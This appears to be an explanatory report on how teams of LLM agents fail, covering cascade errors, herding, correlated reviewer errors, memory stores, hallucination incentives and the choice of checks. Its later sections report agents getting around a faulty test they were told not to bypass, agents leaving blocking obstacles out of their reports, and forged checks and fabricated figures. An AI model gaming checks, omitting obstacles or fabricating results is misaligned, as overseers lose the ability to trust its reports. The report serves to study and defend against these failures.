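In an invented example, a company sets up a researcher agent, an analyst agent and a writer agent to find out how much a country with 3 million homes spends on heat pumps each year. The researcher finds a trade association's page with the words "480,000 heat pumps installed". This is the number in use, but the researcher mistakes it for annual sales, which are 60,000. The analyst multiplies the 480,000 by an average price of €9,000.

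| Agent | What it passes on | How it could have caught the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 480,000 heat pumps installed per year | The page gives no period, so the agent could have looked for one |
| Analyst | A market of €4.32 billion a year | At that rate, every home would get a heat pump in just over six years |
| Writer | "Industry data put the market at €4.3 billion a year" | The report's introduction says that 16% of homes have a heat pump, which is also 480,000 |

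The true market is €540 million, an eighth of the figure in the report. The researcher could have caught the error most easily, because the page was already open. The analyst never saw the page and could only judge whether the number was plausible. By the time the work reached the writer, the 480,000 had become an amount of money, so searching the draft for the original number would have found nothing. The writer also made a small mistake by crediting the association with a market value it never published.

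If a reviewer compares each agent's output only with its input, the analyst and the writer look almost faultless, because their main errors are cascade errors. To find the root error, the reviewer has to compare the final claim with the web page.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which a chain of agents turned thin evidence into a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found anything substantial.

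### How teams of agents fail

In 2025 Mert Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known catalogue of such failures, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It lists 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the result. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), its dataset now contains 1,642 runs from seven agent frameworks, and a language model labelled them.

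*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an earlier version with just over 200 runs. Design accounted for 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents for 36.9% and checking for 21.3%. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists withholding information and ignoring what another agent reported among the misalignment failures. The percentages are rough and have changed between revisions, according to *Maat* (2026). But if roughly a third of failures arise between agents, testing each agent separately will miss many of them.

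Keeping agents' contexts separate prevents some failures and worsens others. Cemri and colleagues mostly studied agents that share a workspace, while *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents with private contexts. Teams with private contexts have no shared conversation history to lose, but their agents are more prone to distort the scope of a task when they delegate it. In both kinds of team, agents can delegate work and then fail to use the result.

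An operator can't learn from a taxonomy whether a single agent would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, 2025) compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget. They also estimated from the text of the runs how much extra work coordination failures cause, shown in the last column of the table.

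| Arrangement | How agents exchange work | Tasks solved | Average turns | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No exchange | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Each works alone, and the system joins the outputs | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | Agents debate and reach a consensus | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | A coordinator assigns work and checks it | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
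| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between workers | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks and the single agent failed 53.4%, a ratio of about 1.2, so the error factor of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. The other three arrangements had failure rates within two percentage points of the single agent's. When Kim and colleagues controlled for their other measures of coordination, the error factor had no significant relationship with success. The data fit the idea that a coordinator keeps errors from spreading, but they don't establish it.

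The independent arrangement was also weak because the system joined the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, and each agent had only part of the budget. Its poor result is a reason not to combine agents' work unchecked, but it is weak evidence about how well it works to run several full attempts and choose among them.

The kind of task mattered much more than how the agents were arranged. On financial analysis, where different agents can look into regulation, company filings and operations at the same time, a coordinated team solved 63.1% of tasks and a single agent 34.9%. On planning tasks in Minecraft, the team scored 28.2% and the single agent 56.8%. A single agent could make an item by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The team assigned one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget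 on messages.

Kim and colleagues suggest that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. There are exceptions. On a set of office tasks, debate between agents raised the score from 62.9% to 66.4%. The short runs are a bigger limitation for anyone planning a long one, since the single agent averaged only seven turns. After 300 steps, an agent's context may be full of old mistakes. Splitting the work would give each agent a shorter and perhaps cleaner history, but this experiment hardly tests that advantage.

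*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors the way epidemiologists model infections. In each round, β is the chance that an agent picks up an error from another agent it reads, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it. While few agents hold the error, it spreads if βρ > δ, where ρ (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of who reads whom) is roughly the number of others each agent reads. If four agents all read one another, ρ is 3. With β = 0.1, the error spreads unless agents have at least a 30% chance of dropping it each round. If each agent reads only one other in a ring, ρ is 1 and a 10% chance is enough to stop the spread.

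In a one-way chain, such as the heat pump team, ρ is 0, so the error can't circulate and grow. It can still reach the last agent, whose output the client reads.

In the experiments in *From Spark to Fire*, errors spread quickly through arrangements with a central hub and built up more slowly when agents communicated as peers. Kim and colleagues' error factors show the opposite, with peer arrangements doing worse than those with a hub. The most likely explanation is that some hubs check work before passing it on, while others just relay it and so quickly spread any mistake to every agent.

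### Groups that settle on the wrong answer

Discussion can lose information even when no agent starts with a false belief. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports tests in which groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring or buying property. The facts that all four agents had favored the wrong option, but the facts that only individual agents had should have been enough to show which option was right. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models tested did so 17% to 36% of the time. Each figure comes from 400 episodes.

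Those weaker groups would have done better by tossing a coin, although together they had all the information they needed. A better model fixed most of this failure, which bears on Cemri and colleagues' conclusion, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), that better models won't be enough to fix failures of this kind. But even the Mythos 5 groups scored about 15 points lower than a single agent, so it makes sense to put all the facts in one context if they fit.

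When agents debate a question, they can also talk one another out of a correct answer. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate among copies of the same model often did worse than one copy working alone. Their teams of ten small models (7 or 8 billion parameters each) debated hard mathematics and knowledge questions for three rounds. Shehata and Li (2026) report a related effect in 12,804 runs on three benchmarks. In teams dominated by closely related models, adding agents made wrong answers more stable instead of making right ones more likely.

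*Physics of Agents* (Zou, 2026), which covers more than 10,000 groups of agents, found the opposite. Communication raised accuracy on mathematics questions, and agents with the correct answer influenced the others most. Both results could be right. Seeing a correct solution helps if an agent can recognize it as correct, which is often possible in mathematics. If the question is so hard that most of the team starts out wrong and no agent can verify the right answer, agents can judge an answer only by how many others hold it and how sure they sound. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that agents gave up their own answers most readily when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident.

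*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on whether agents follow each other's choices, which tested their taste in songs. Each agent chose four songs to read from a list of 48 newly generated ones, known only by title and lyrics, and recommended any it liked. For each of 13 models, one group of 1,440 agents chose without seeing other agents' recommendations. Sixteen groups of 720 saw a running count of recommendations, and in half of those groups the list also put the most popular songs first.

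All 13 models moved away from what they had recommended independently. For every model, when songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent group did. Models that reason before answering followed the crowd much less than other models, and GPT-5 came close to the level of people in an older experiment with the same basic design.

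A song has no correct rating, so the experiment can't show how often agents converge on a false fact. The comparison with people is also loose, because the people heard different songs and downloaded them instead of recommending them. But the design resembles a common setup in which agents work through a shared list of possible causes or sources and can see which ones earlier agents chose. It takes no extra work to hide those choices until each agent has made its own.

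*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why a larger group may not help. If each agent attends to only a few sources, the number of independent opinions the group effectively pools has an upper limit, however many agents join.

### When a fresh agent does catch the mistake

A second agent can still help if it reviews the work with an empty context, because it hasn't read the first agent's wrong turns and can't be misled by them. GPT-4o's 14-point loss after a long conversation shows how much a fresh start can help. In the Pokémon run, the second copy of Gemini read the same context as the player and picked up the same fixations.

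Kim and colleagues' data partly support the argument. Arrangements with some form of cross-checking reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% in financial analysis, where figures are easy to verify. With a coordinator, agents failed to use information they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. But overall success rates hardly changed. Coordination used much of the same fixed budget, which may have cancelled the benefit. An operator who can pay for review separately might do better.

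Anthropic's test on software vulnerabilities suggests that separate agents can also find a few things that a large team misses. A team of 45 agents chose its own targets and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each finding was valid and new. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 vulnerabilities. Independent agents, each with its own section of code, found 21. The team used about four times as much text and searched a wider area. In the core code that both searched, the two methods were about equally efficient. Twelve vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so the independent agents found nine that the team missed. The test didn't include a team without review, so it doesn't show how much the review contributed.

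A fresh agent seems most useful when it can see the original evidence and that evidence can settle the claim. In the heat pump example, a reviewer given the web page and asked "Is this a yearly figure?" would probably catch the mistake. A reviewer given only the analyst's spreadsheet would confirm that 480,000 times €9,000 is €4.32 billion, and would probably miss it.

### Why agreement can be weak evidence

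Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, all three miss an error with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. Suppose instead that half of each reviewer's misses are common to all three. Then all three miss the same 10% of errors. Of the other 90%, each reviewer independently misses one in nine, which adds 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1%. The team misses 10.1% of errors, nearly 13 times as many as if all their misses were independent. Adding more reviewers who also miss that 10% would not bring the figure below 10%.

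*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government, describes two routes to false agreement. Agents that communicate may drift toward the apparent majority, and agents that share a base model may make the same mistake without communicating. Anthropic saw many cases of the second kind. In one project, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their code branches the same name.

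Models from different companies can make similar errors, which limits the benefit of using several. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If three forecasts have errors of equal size with a correlation of 0.77, their average is only as accurate as that of about 1.2 independent forecasts.

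That number probably overstates the shared blind spots. An event that nobody could have foreseen makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if the models reason quite differently. The human range also comes from other research. The three reviewers with half their misses in common have a correlation of 0.44, so shared mistakes can do a lot of damage at correlations well below 0.77.

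*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another, and the errors of 20 models that assessed résumés. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same answer. Errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models than among weak ones, and models with a common origin tended to agree more. The two best models available may therefore be the two most likely to miss the same mistake when used as reviewers.

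Mixing models isn't a reliable remedy either. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model, while those that debated gained about 2 points.

Reviewers may catch more errors when they are given different evidence than when they are given different names or personalities. One can read the source, another can recalculate the figure from separate data, and a third can run the program. If all three methods reach the same number, that is stronger support than three models approving the same paragraph.

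### Memory that outlasts the task

Some harnesses save notes from earlier tasks in a memory store and include the relevant-looking ones in the context of a new task. A wrong note can then do harm long after the run that produced it ends.

Suppose an agent stores one lesson per task, 2% of lessons are wrong, and each new task retrieves five at random. Then 9.6% of tasks (1 − 0.98⁵) begin with at least one wrong lesson. If a filter removes 70% of the wrong lessons and none of the good ones before the agent stores them, the share of tasks that begin with a wrong lesson falls to 3.0%.

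Wrong lessons in a store can also lead to more wrong lessons. Suppose that a task that starts with a wrong lesson is 10 percentage points more likely to store another, and that new lessons gradually replace old ones. The share of wrong lessons then settles at about 3.7% instead of 2%. If the increase is 30 points, the share settles at about 25%. It is so much higher because each wrong lesson now leads to more than one new one (5 × 0.3 = 1.5). These inputs are invented, but an operator can estimate the real ones by checking a sample of stored notes.

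Some evidence suggests that agents repeat what they find in memory. In 2025 Zidi Xiong and colleagues found that when an agent retrieved a record of a similar task, its output tended to resemble the stored output, so mistakes in the records carried over. Selectively adding and deleting records worked better than keeping everything.

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 experiments with six models on how bad practice spreads through shared records, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026). The programming exercises contained a faulty automated test. The agents had instructions not to get around it and could report the problem instead. In one team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a colleague's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of agents whose shared records contained only legitimate work.

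The shared records covered work within an experiment, so this isn't a direct test of a memory store that lasts for months. The experiment also tested a forbidden shortcut rather than a false belief. But the contrast is very large, and it shows why it is dangerous to store "the check accepted this" as proof that a method is right. The results also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5.5 identifying the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

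Rejecting bad work at the end didn't fully solve the problem. In a separate experiment, 59 of 172 agents (34%) still broke the rule even though a reviewing model rejected almost every improper solution. After a single violation was planted in networks of 256 agents, rule-breaking rose from 11% to 30% over several rounds, though warnings from agents that followed the rules limited the spread. So it may be worth deleting the record of a failed method and also storing a warning about it.

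Deleting unsourced entries from summaries helped Min and Chen's agents, but those agents could still read the original instructions. In a memory store, the original evidence may no longer exist, so deleting every unsourced note could permanently remove useful knowledge. It would be safer to require a source when the agent writes the note, and to mark the note as provisional until something outside the agent confirms the result of the task. Each note should also name the run it came from, so that an operator who finds a mistake in that run can find the notes based on it.

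### What a handover should carry

The researcher in the heat pump example could have prevented the whole error with a slightly longer message.

| Part of the handover | What the researcher could have written |
|---|---|
| The task, in the user's words | How much does the country spend on heat pumps each year? |
| Each claim, with its source and the exact passage | "480,000 heat pumps installed", from the trade association's page |
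| What the agent checked, and how | Read the whole page and found no dates. Found no second source |
| What it assumed or worked out for itself | That 480,000 is a yearly figure |
| What remains undone | Confirm annual sales and find an average price |

The fourth row matters most here because it separates what the page says from what the agent concluded. With it, the analyst would have known which number to doubt. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* similarly recommends that summaries record which pieces of evidence support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

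If an agent has changed files or sent messages, the handover must also list those changes and their current state. It should quote any rules that still apply word for word, since summaries tend to lose them.

A harness can enforce some of this without a language model. *Maat* describes checks that every required field is present and that names and other details stay consistent between handovers. Such checks would catch a missing source, but they would not have caught the 480,000, because it stayed the same until it reached the analyst.

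A filled-in field doesn't prove that the agent did the work, either. A quarter of the Villanova failures began with something an agent had made up, such as a fact or a check. So the "checked" row should point to a saved page, a query result or a test log, and the receiving agent should open the one its own work depends on most before it starts. The analyst needed only one number from the researcher, and opening one page would have shown that it had no date.

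## Why confident wrong results are harder to catch than crashes

When the researcher agent in the heat pump example mistook the number of units in use for yearly sales, no program crashed and no tool returned an error. Most ordinary software safeguards depend on a signal like these. A program raises an exception when it can't continue, a command returns a nonzero exit code when it fails, and a format check rejects text where a number should be. The harness can then retry the step or stop the run. But 480,000 is a valid number, and a wrong answer in the right format triggers none of these signals.

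The heat pump figure is a silent failure, meaning one that leaves no error message, crash or other visible sign. Searching the logs for suspicious text doesn't reveal many silent failures. Rahman and colleagues audited unsafe actions and found that a scan for text patterns missed 77% of them.

### What filtering out the visible failures achieves

In TRAVERSE, about 84% of failed coding and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct. If an operator starts 1,000 runs, 200 fail, and the same share of those failures ends this way, the harness flags 32 and misses 168. Discarding the 32 leaves 968 results, of which 168 (17%) are wrong, only slightly below the original 20%.

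If a reviewer then catches half of the wrong results and rejects no good ones, 84 of the remaining 884 results are wrong, or 9.5%. To reduce that to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch 160 of the 168 wrong results.

If a share f of runs fails, a share s of those failures is silent, and a reviewer catches a share c of the silent ones, then the share of delivered results that are wrong is fs(1 − c) / (1 − f + fs(1 − c)). The table uses f = 20%.

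| Share of failures that are silent | Wrong results after discarding visible failures | After a reviewer also catches half the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 84% | 17.4% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 5.9% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Retrying the visible failures doesn't reduce the share of wrong results. If the operator reruns the 32 flagged tasks until none fails visibly, and their results are correct as often as the others, there are 1,000 results instead of 968. The share of wrong ones is still 17.4%, or about 174 results. The retried tasks are probably harder than average, which would raise the share slightly.

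The 84% is a proxy, because some of those runs may have timed out or failed a test, which a harness would have detected. An operator can get a better number by counting how many of the last 50 results found to be wrong had been flagged by the harness.

### Why models sound sure when they are wrong

A language model learns to write from text by people who mostly knew their subject, or at least wrote as if they did. It can write in the same confident style even when it lacks the relevant fact.

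*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains in two steps why this produces false statements and why they persist. The first step concerns pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

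The second step is grading. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right. If a benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who tune a model to do well on such tests will teach it to guess.

OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models when it published the paper. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

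Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score answers instead of adding more tests for hallucination. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and the penalty for a wrong answer would be t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. The penalty is one point at a 50% threshold and nine points at 90%. A model with a 30% chance of being right would lose 0.4 points on average by guessing at the 50% threshold, so it should decline to answer.

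The same incentive applies to agents. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark, among the tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. An agent that stops and reports that it can't reproduce a bug gets the same score as one that submits a broken fix, and a lower score than one whose guess happens to pass.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations alongside the grading argument. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. This proof is largely compatible with the grading argument, because a model can avoid false statements by declining to answer, and Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't decline often enough. The other explanation is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer answers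 that agree with them.

Some evidence suggests that preference training also affects how sure a model sounds. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's stated probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after later training. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that people who compared answers for preference training tended to give lower ratings to answers that expressed uncertainty.

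Soon after the paper came out, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield raised a commercial objection in The Conversation. He argued that if a chatbot answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions, many of its users would leave, so companies have a reason to let their models guess whatever the benchmarks reward. This seems right about chatbots, but the argument is weaker for unsupervised agents, because a company that has paid for a six-hour run would usually rather be told that it failed than find out from a customer.

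### How often current models guess

Guessing rates now differ too much between models for any single shared cause to explain them fully. The most useful figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a test that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. An update in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy.

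Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer. The table's figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is calculated from that model's other scores, and the figures for the GPT models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

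| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | about 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 55% |
| LFM3-1.7B | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 4% |

The guessing rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of declining, and it is easy to misread as an error rate. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, the highest share of any model. Its net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Those wrong answers make up 57% of the questions it didn't get right, but only about 13% of the answers it gives. The guessing rate can even rise when a model improves. If Fable declined one fewer question in every hundred and answered it correctly, its guessing rate would go up to 60%.

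A model can have a low rate without being able to answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a low rate because it usually declines questions it can't answer correctly.

Google and OpenAI face much the same leaderboards, but their models' guessing rates are about 55 points apart. Developers evidently have a lot of control over guessing, whatever the benchmarks reward. The rate can also change quickly. An earlier post by Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the older version of the test. That 51% isn't comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because the questions changed in between.

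The latest version of the Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking from Artificial Analysis (2026), does some of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. It gives 5% of the weight to not guessing and 10% to accuracy on the same questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra cut its guessing rate from 59% to 4% with no loss of accuracy, its score would rise by about 2.8 points. By comparison, the two models just below it, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5, are one point apart. The index therefore gives models a real incentive to guess less, but some guesses are right, so a model that guessed less would lose part of the gain through lower accuracy.

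All this concerns questions that a model answers from memory, but an agent can look things up. An agent that guesses a function's name will usually get an error message immediately, but if it guesses the date a regulation took effect and doesn't check, no tool will return an error.

### Whether an agent can tell that it has failed

If agents could identify which of their runs had gone wrong, an operator could ask them. Language models have some of this ability. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large models were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that how sure they were roughly matched how often they were right. The models could also estimate whether their own answers were true.

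Agents seem to do worse on long tasks. In early 2026, Jean Kaddour and colleagues asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident throughout, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. In 2025, Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task. Including examples of past failures in the context made some models more cautious but had little effect on others.

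Overconfident estimates can still be useful if failed runs get lower numbers than successful ones. If an agent gave 95% to every run that succeeded and 85% to every run that failed, it would be badly calibrated, but an operator could sort the runs perfectly with a cutoff at 90%. Barkan and colleagues found that most models' estimates separated successes from failures better than chance, though newer and larger models weren't generally better at this.

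In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, agents' estimates of their own success tended to separate successes from failures at least as well when made before a task as when made afterward, even though the agent knows much more by the end. An estimate made before the run can only reflect how hard the task looks. If reviewing the finished work doesn't improve the estimate, the agent is probably judging the task rather than its own attempt, much like the early-warning monitors that scored barely above chance among runs of the same task. Such estimates can help an operator decide which tasks to give an agent, but not which of several finished attempts at the same task to discard.

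Kaddour and colleagues got the best calibration when they asked the agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. An operator who wants a self-assessment should therefore ask for specific faults. Even then, the agent is unlikely to report a mistake that it accepted as fact early in the run.

### False beliefs, omitted obstacles and fabricated results

A confident wrong report can have very different causes, and an operator needs different evidence to detect each one. Suppose a company asks an agent to add up its sales from 12 monthly files, and the March file has a problem.

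| What happened | What the agent's history contains | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief: the March file is a mislabelled copy of February's, and the agent adds it in | Nothing about a problem | Comparing the files with each other or with the bank account |
| Omitted obstacle: the March file is missing, so the agent adds up 11 months and calls the result the yearly total | An error message about the missing file | Comparing the report with the history |
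| Fabricated result: the March file is missing, so the agent invents a figure and presents it as March's sales | The error message, and a number with no source | Tracing every number back to a file |

All three reports could contain the same sort of plausible total in the same sort of neat table.

The agent with the false belief has reported accurately on everything in its history, so if asked whether the total is right, it will probably say yes again. Someone has to check the actual state of the world to find the error, as with most of the false reports of "done" in the grid experiment.

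An omitted obstacle is easier to find because the evidence is already in the history, but a person who reads only the final report won't see it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as the older model on most other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions.

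OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behavior under the heading "Blocker Deception". "Deception" implies intent, which an operator may not need to establish, because a report that doesn't mention a missing file misleads its reader just as badly if the model left out that detail to save space. Mowshowitz (2026) is more worried in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card. He argues that evaluations will become more misleading and challenges harder over time, so similar alignment scores mean developers are losing ground.

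Omissions also appeared in a test outside OpenAI. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on questions about code because it was more likely to omit key facts, though these were facts about the code and not about the model's own failures. Both models also use fewer output tokens than their predecessors on demanding tasks, so they may simply be leaving more out. Nobody seems to have tested whether that explains the omissions in OpenAI's tests.

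Fabrication is the most serious of the three, because the report contains something there was never any evidence for. The forged checks in TRAVERSE would mislead even a reviewer who asked for proof that the agent had tested its work. But a fabricated number can be easier to expose than the mislabelled March file, because it has no source. A reviewer who insists on seeing one will get either a file that doesn't contain the number or another fabrication.

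These categories can overlap. An agent may invent a placeholder number at step 40, lose the note marking it as a placeholder when the harness compacts the history, and report the number at step 200 as a fact it now wrongly believes. Rahman and colleagues found that errors in checking the work or declaring it finished are concentrated late in a run, which is also when the agent is most likely to have forgotten an early placeholder.

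### Why people miss these errors

People are the obvious check on automated systems, and researchers have studied how well they do this job for decades. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other available evidence contradicts it. In 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid that was usually reliable. When the aid failed to flag an event that the instruments showed, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid.

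Expertise helps people catch wrong results, but not reliably. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions can't prevent it.

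Language models add well-written explanations to their answers, which can make errors harder to notice. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers to factual questions and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate and people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's judgments became more accurate. Developers could therefore fix part of the problem by changing how models write, but this wouldn't help with errors where the model's internal confidence is high.

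Training can make the problem worse. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval in the standard way, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each output. The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made people more likely to approve wrong answers, by 24% on questions about a long text and 18% on programming problems. Reviewers could write their own tests for the programs, but after training, the wrong programs were harder to read and passed those tests more often.

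Business analysis shows a similar pattern. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks, including one designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The interview notes for that task contained the information the consultants needed, but it contradicted what the spreadsheet seemed to show. Among consultants who worked without AI, 84% reached the right conclusion, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it.

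These studies used older models, and most involved short tasks, so the percentages don't transfer directly to someone reviewing the result of a 300-step run. That reviewer is probably in a worse position to catch errors, because a radiologist can see the whole mammogram, while the reviewer would have to open the log and read for an hour to see what the agent's report leaves out.

Better agents may also make reviewers less attentive. In a 2005 visual search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looking for target objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If reviewing works the same way, cutting an agent's errors by a factor of 50 would cut the errors that slip past the reviewer by a factor of only about 12. That is still a big improvement, but a reviewer's catch rate measured on last year's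 agent may not hold for a better one.

### When a confident error is easy to catch

A confident wrong result is no harder to catch than a crash if a quick check can settle whether the answer is right. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, the checker rejects a false proof however confidently a model presents it. If the model fills a gap with Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, the checker prints a warning. The remaining risk is that the proof is valid but the formal statement isn't quite the theorem that somebody wanted.

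Software tests do the same job less completely. If a test suite caught 90% of the 168 silent failures in the earlier example, 17 of the remaining 817 results would be wrong, or about 2%. But a test covers only what its author thought of. In 2025, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests on 38% of 18 real programming tasks, but none of the passing solutions METR reviewed was ready to use as is. Most needed better documentation, more tests or cleaner code.

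Errors in a report can go unnoticed even when they are easy to check. In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that cited works that don't exist. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the work. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited one of his colleagues with a book he had never heard of. The report had been public for weeks by then, though anyone could have found the error in about a minute by looking up the title.

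A program that crashes once in 50 runs can take days to fix, but the operator at least knows something is wrong and doesn't send the result to a client in the meantime. Confident errors are harder to catch than crashes mainly when checking the answer takes nearly as much work as producing it, as with a literature review or a market forecast.

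## Choosing checks and deciding where to put them

A check adds little if it relies on the same evidence as the agent. In 44 of the 95 failed runs in the Villanova study, Wang and colleagues found that agents had checked something and wrongly approved it. Sixteen of those failures began with a wrong decision, 16 with something an agent made up, and six with a task description garbled as it passed between agents. Asking for a source would have exposed many of the fabrications, but detecting a garbled task requires comparing it with the user's original request.

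The table compares six kinds of check. The last column gives the Villanova study's assessment of in how many of the 95 runs each check would have had access to the error and a way to act on it.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost | Failed runs within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | Output that breaks a stated requirement | Anything nobody wrote a test for | Writing the tests | 20 |
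| Rereading the world | Changes that failed or went to the wrong place | A wrong value that was stored correctly | A step or two per change | 41 |
| Tracing claims to sources | Invented and misread facts | Errors in the source itself | A few minutes per claim | 36 |
| Judge model | Evidence in the log that the agent ignored | False beliefs that nothing in the log contradicts | Another model reading the run | 70 |
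| Repeated runs | Random errors | Errors that every run makes | The whole job again each time | Not assessed |
| Human approval | Actions that nobody wanted | Errors behind a convincing summary | A person's time, and waiting | 31 |

These counts are judgments from the logs, not trials of the checks themselves. Nearly all the runs involved answering questions rather than writing software, which probably explains the low count for tests.

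Two simpler measures also did well. Written acceptance criteria, fixed before the run starts, would have been relevant in 64 runs, and a rule that stops an agent when it makes no progress would have been relevant in 38. The criteria are worth writing in any case, because every other check needs something to compare the result with.

### What each check is good for

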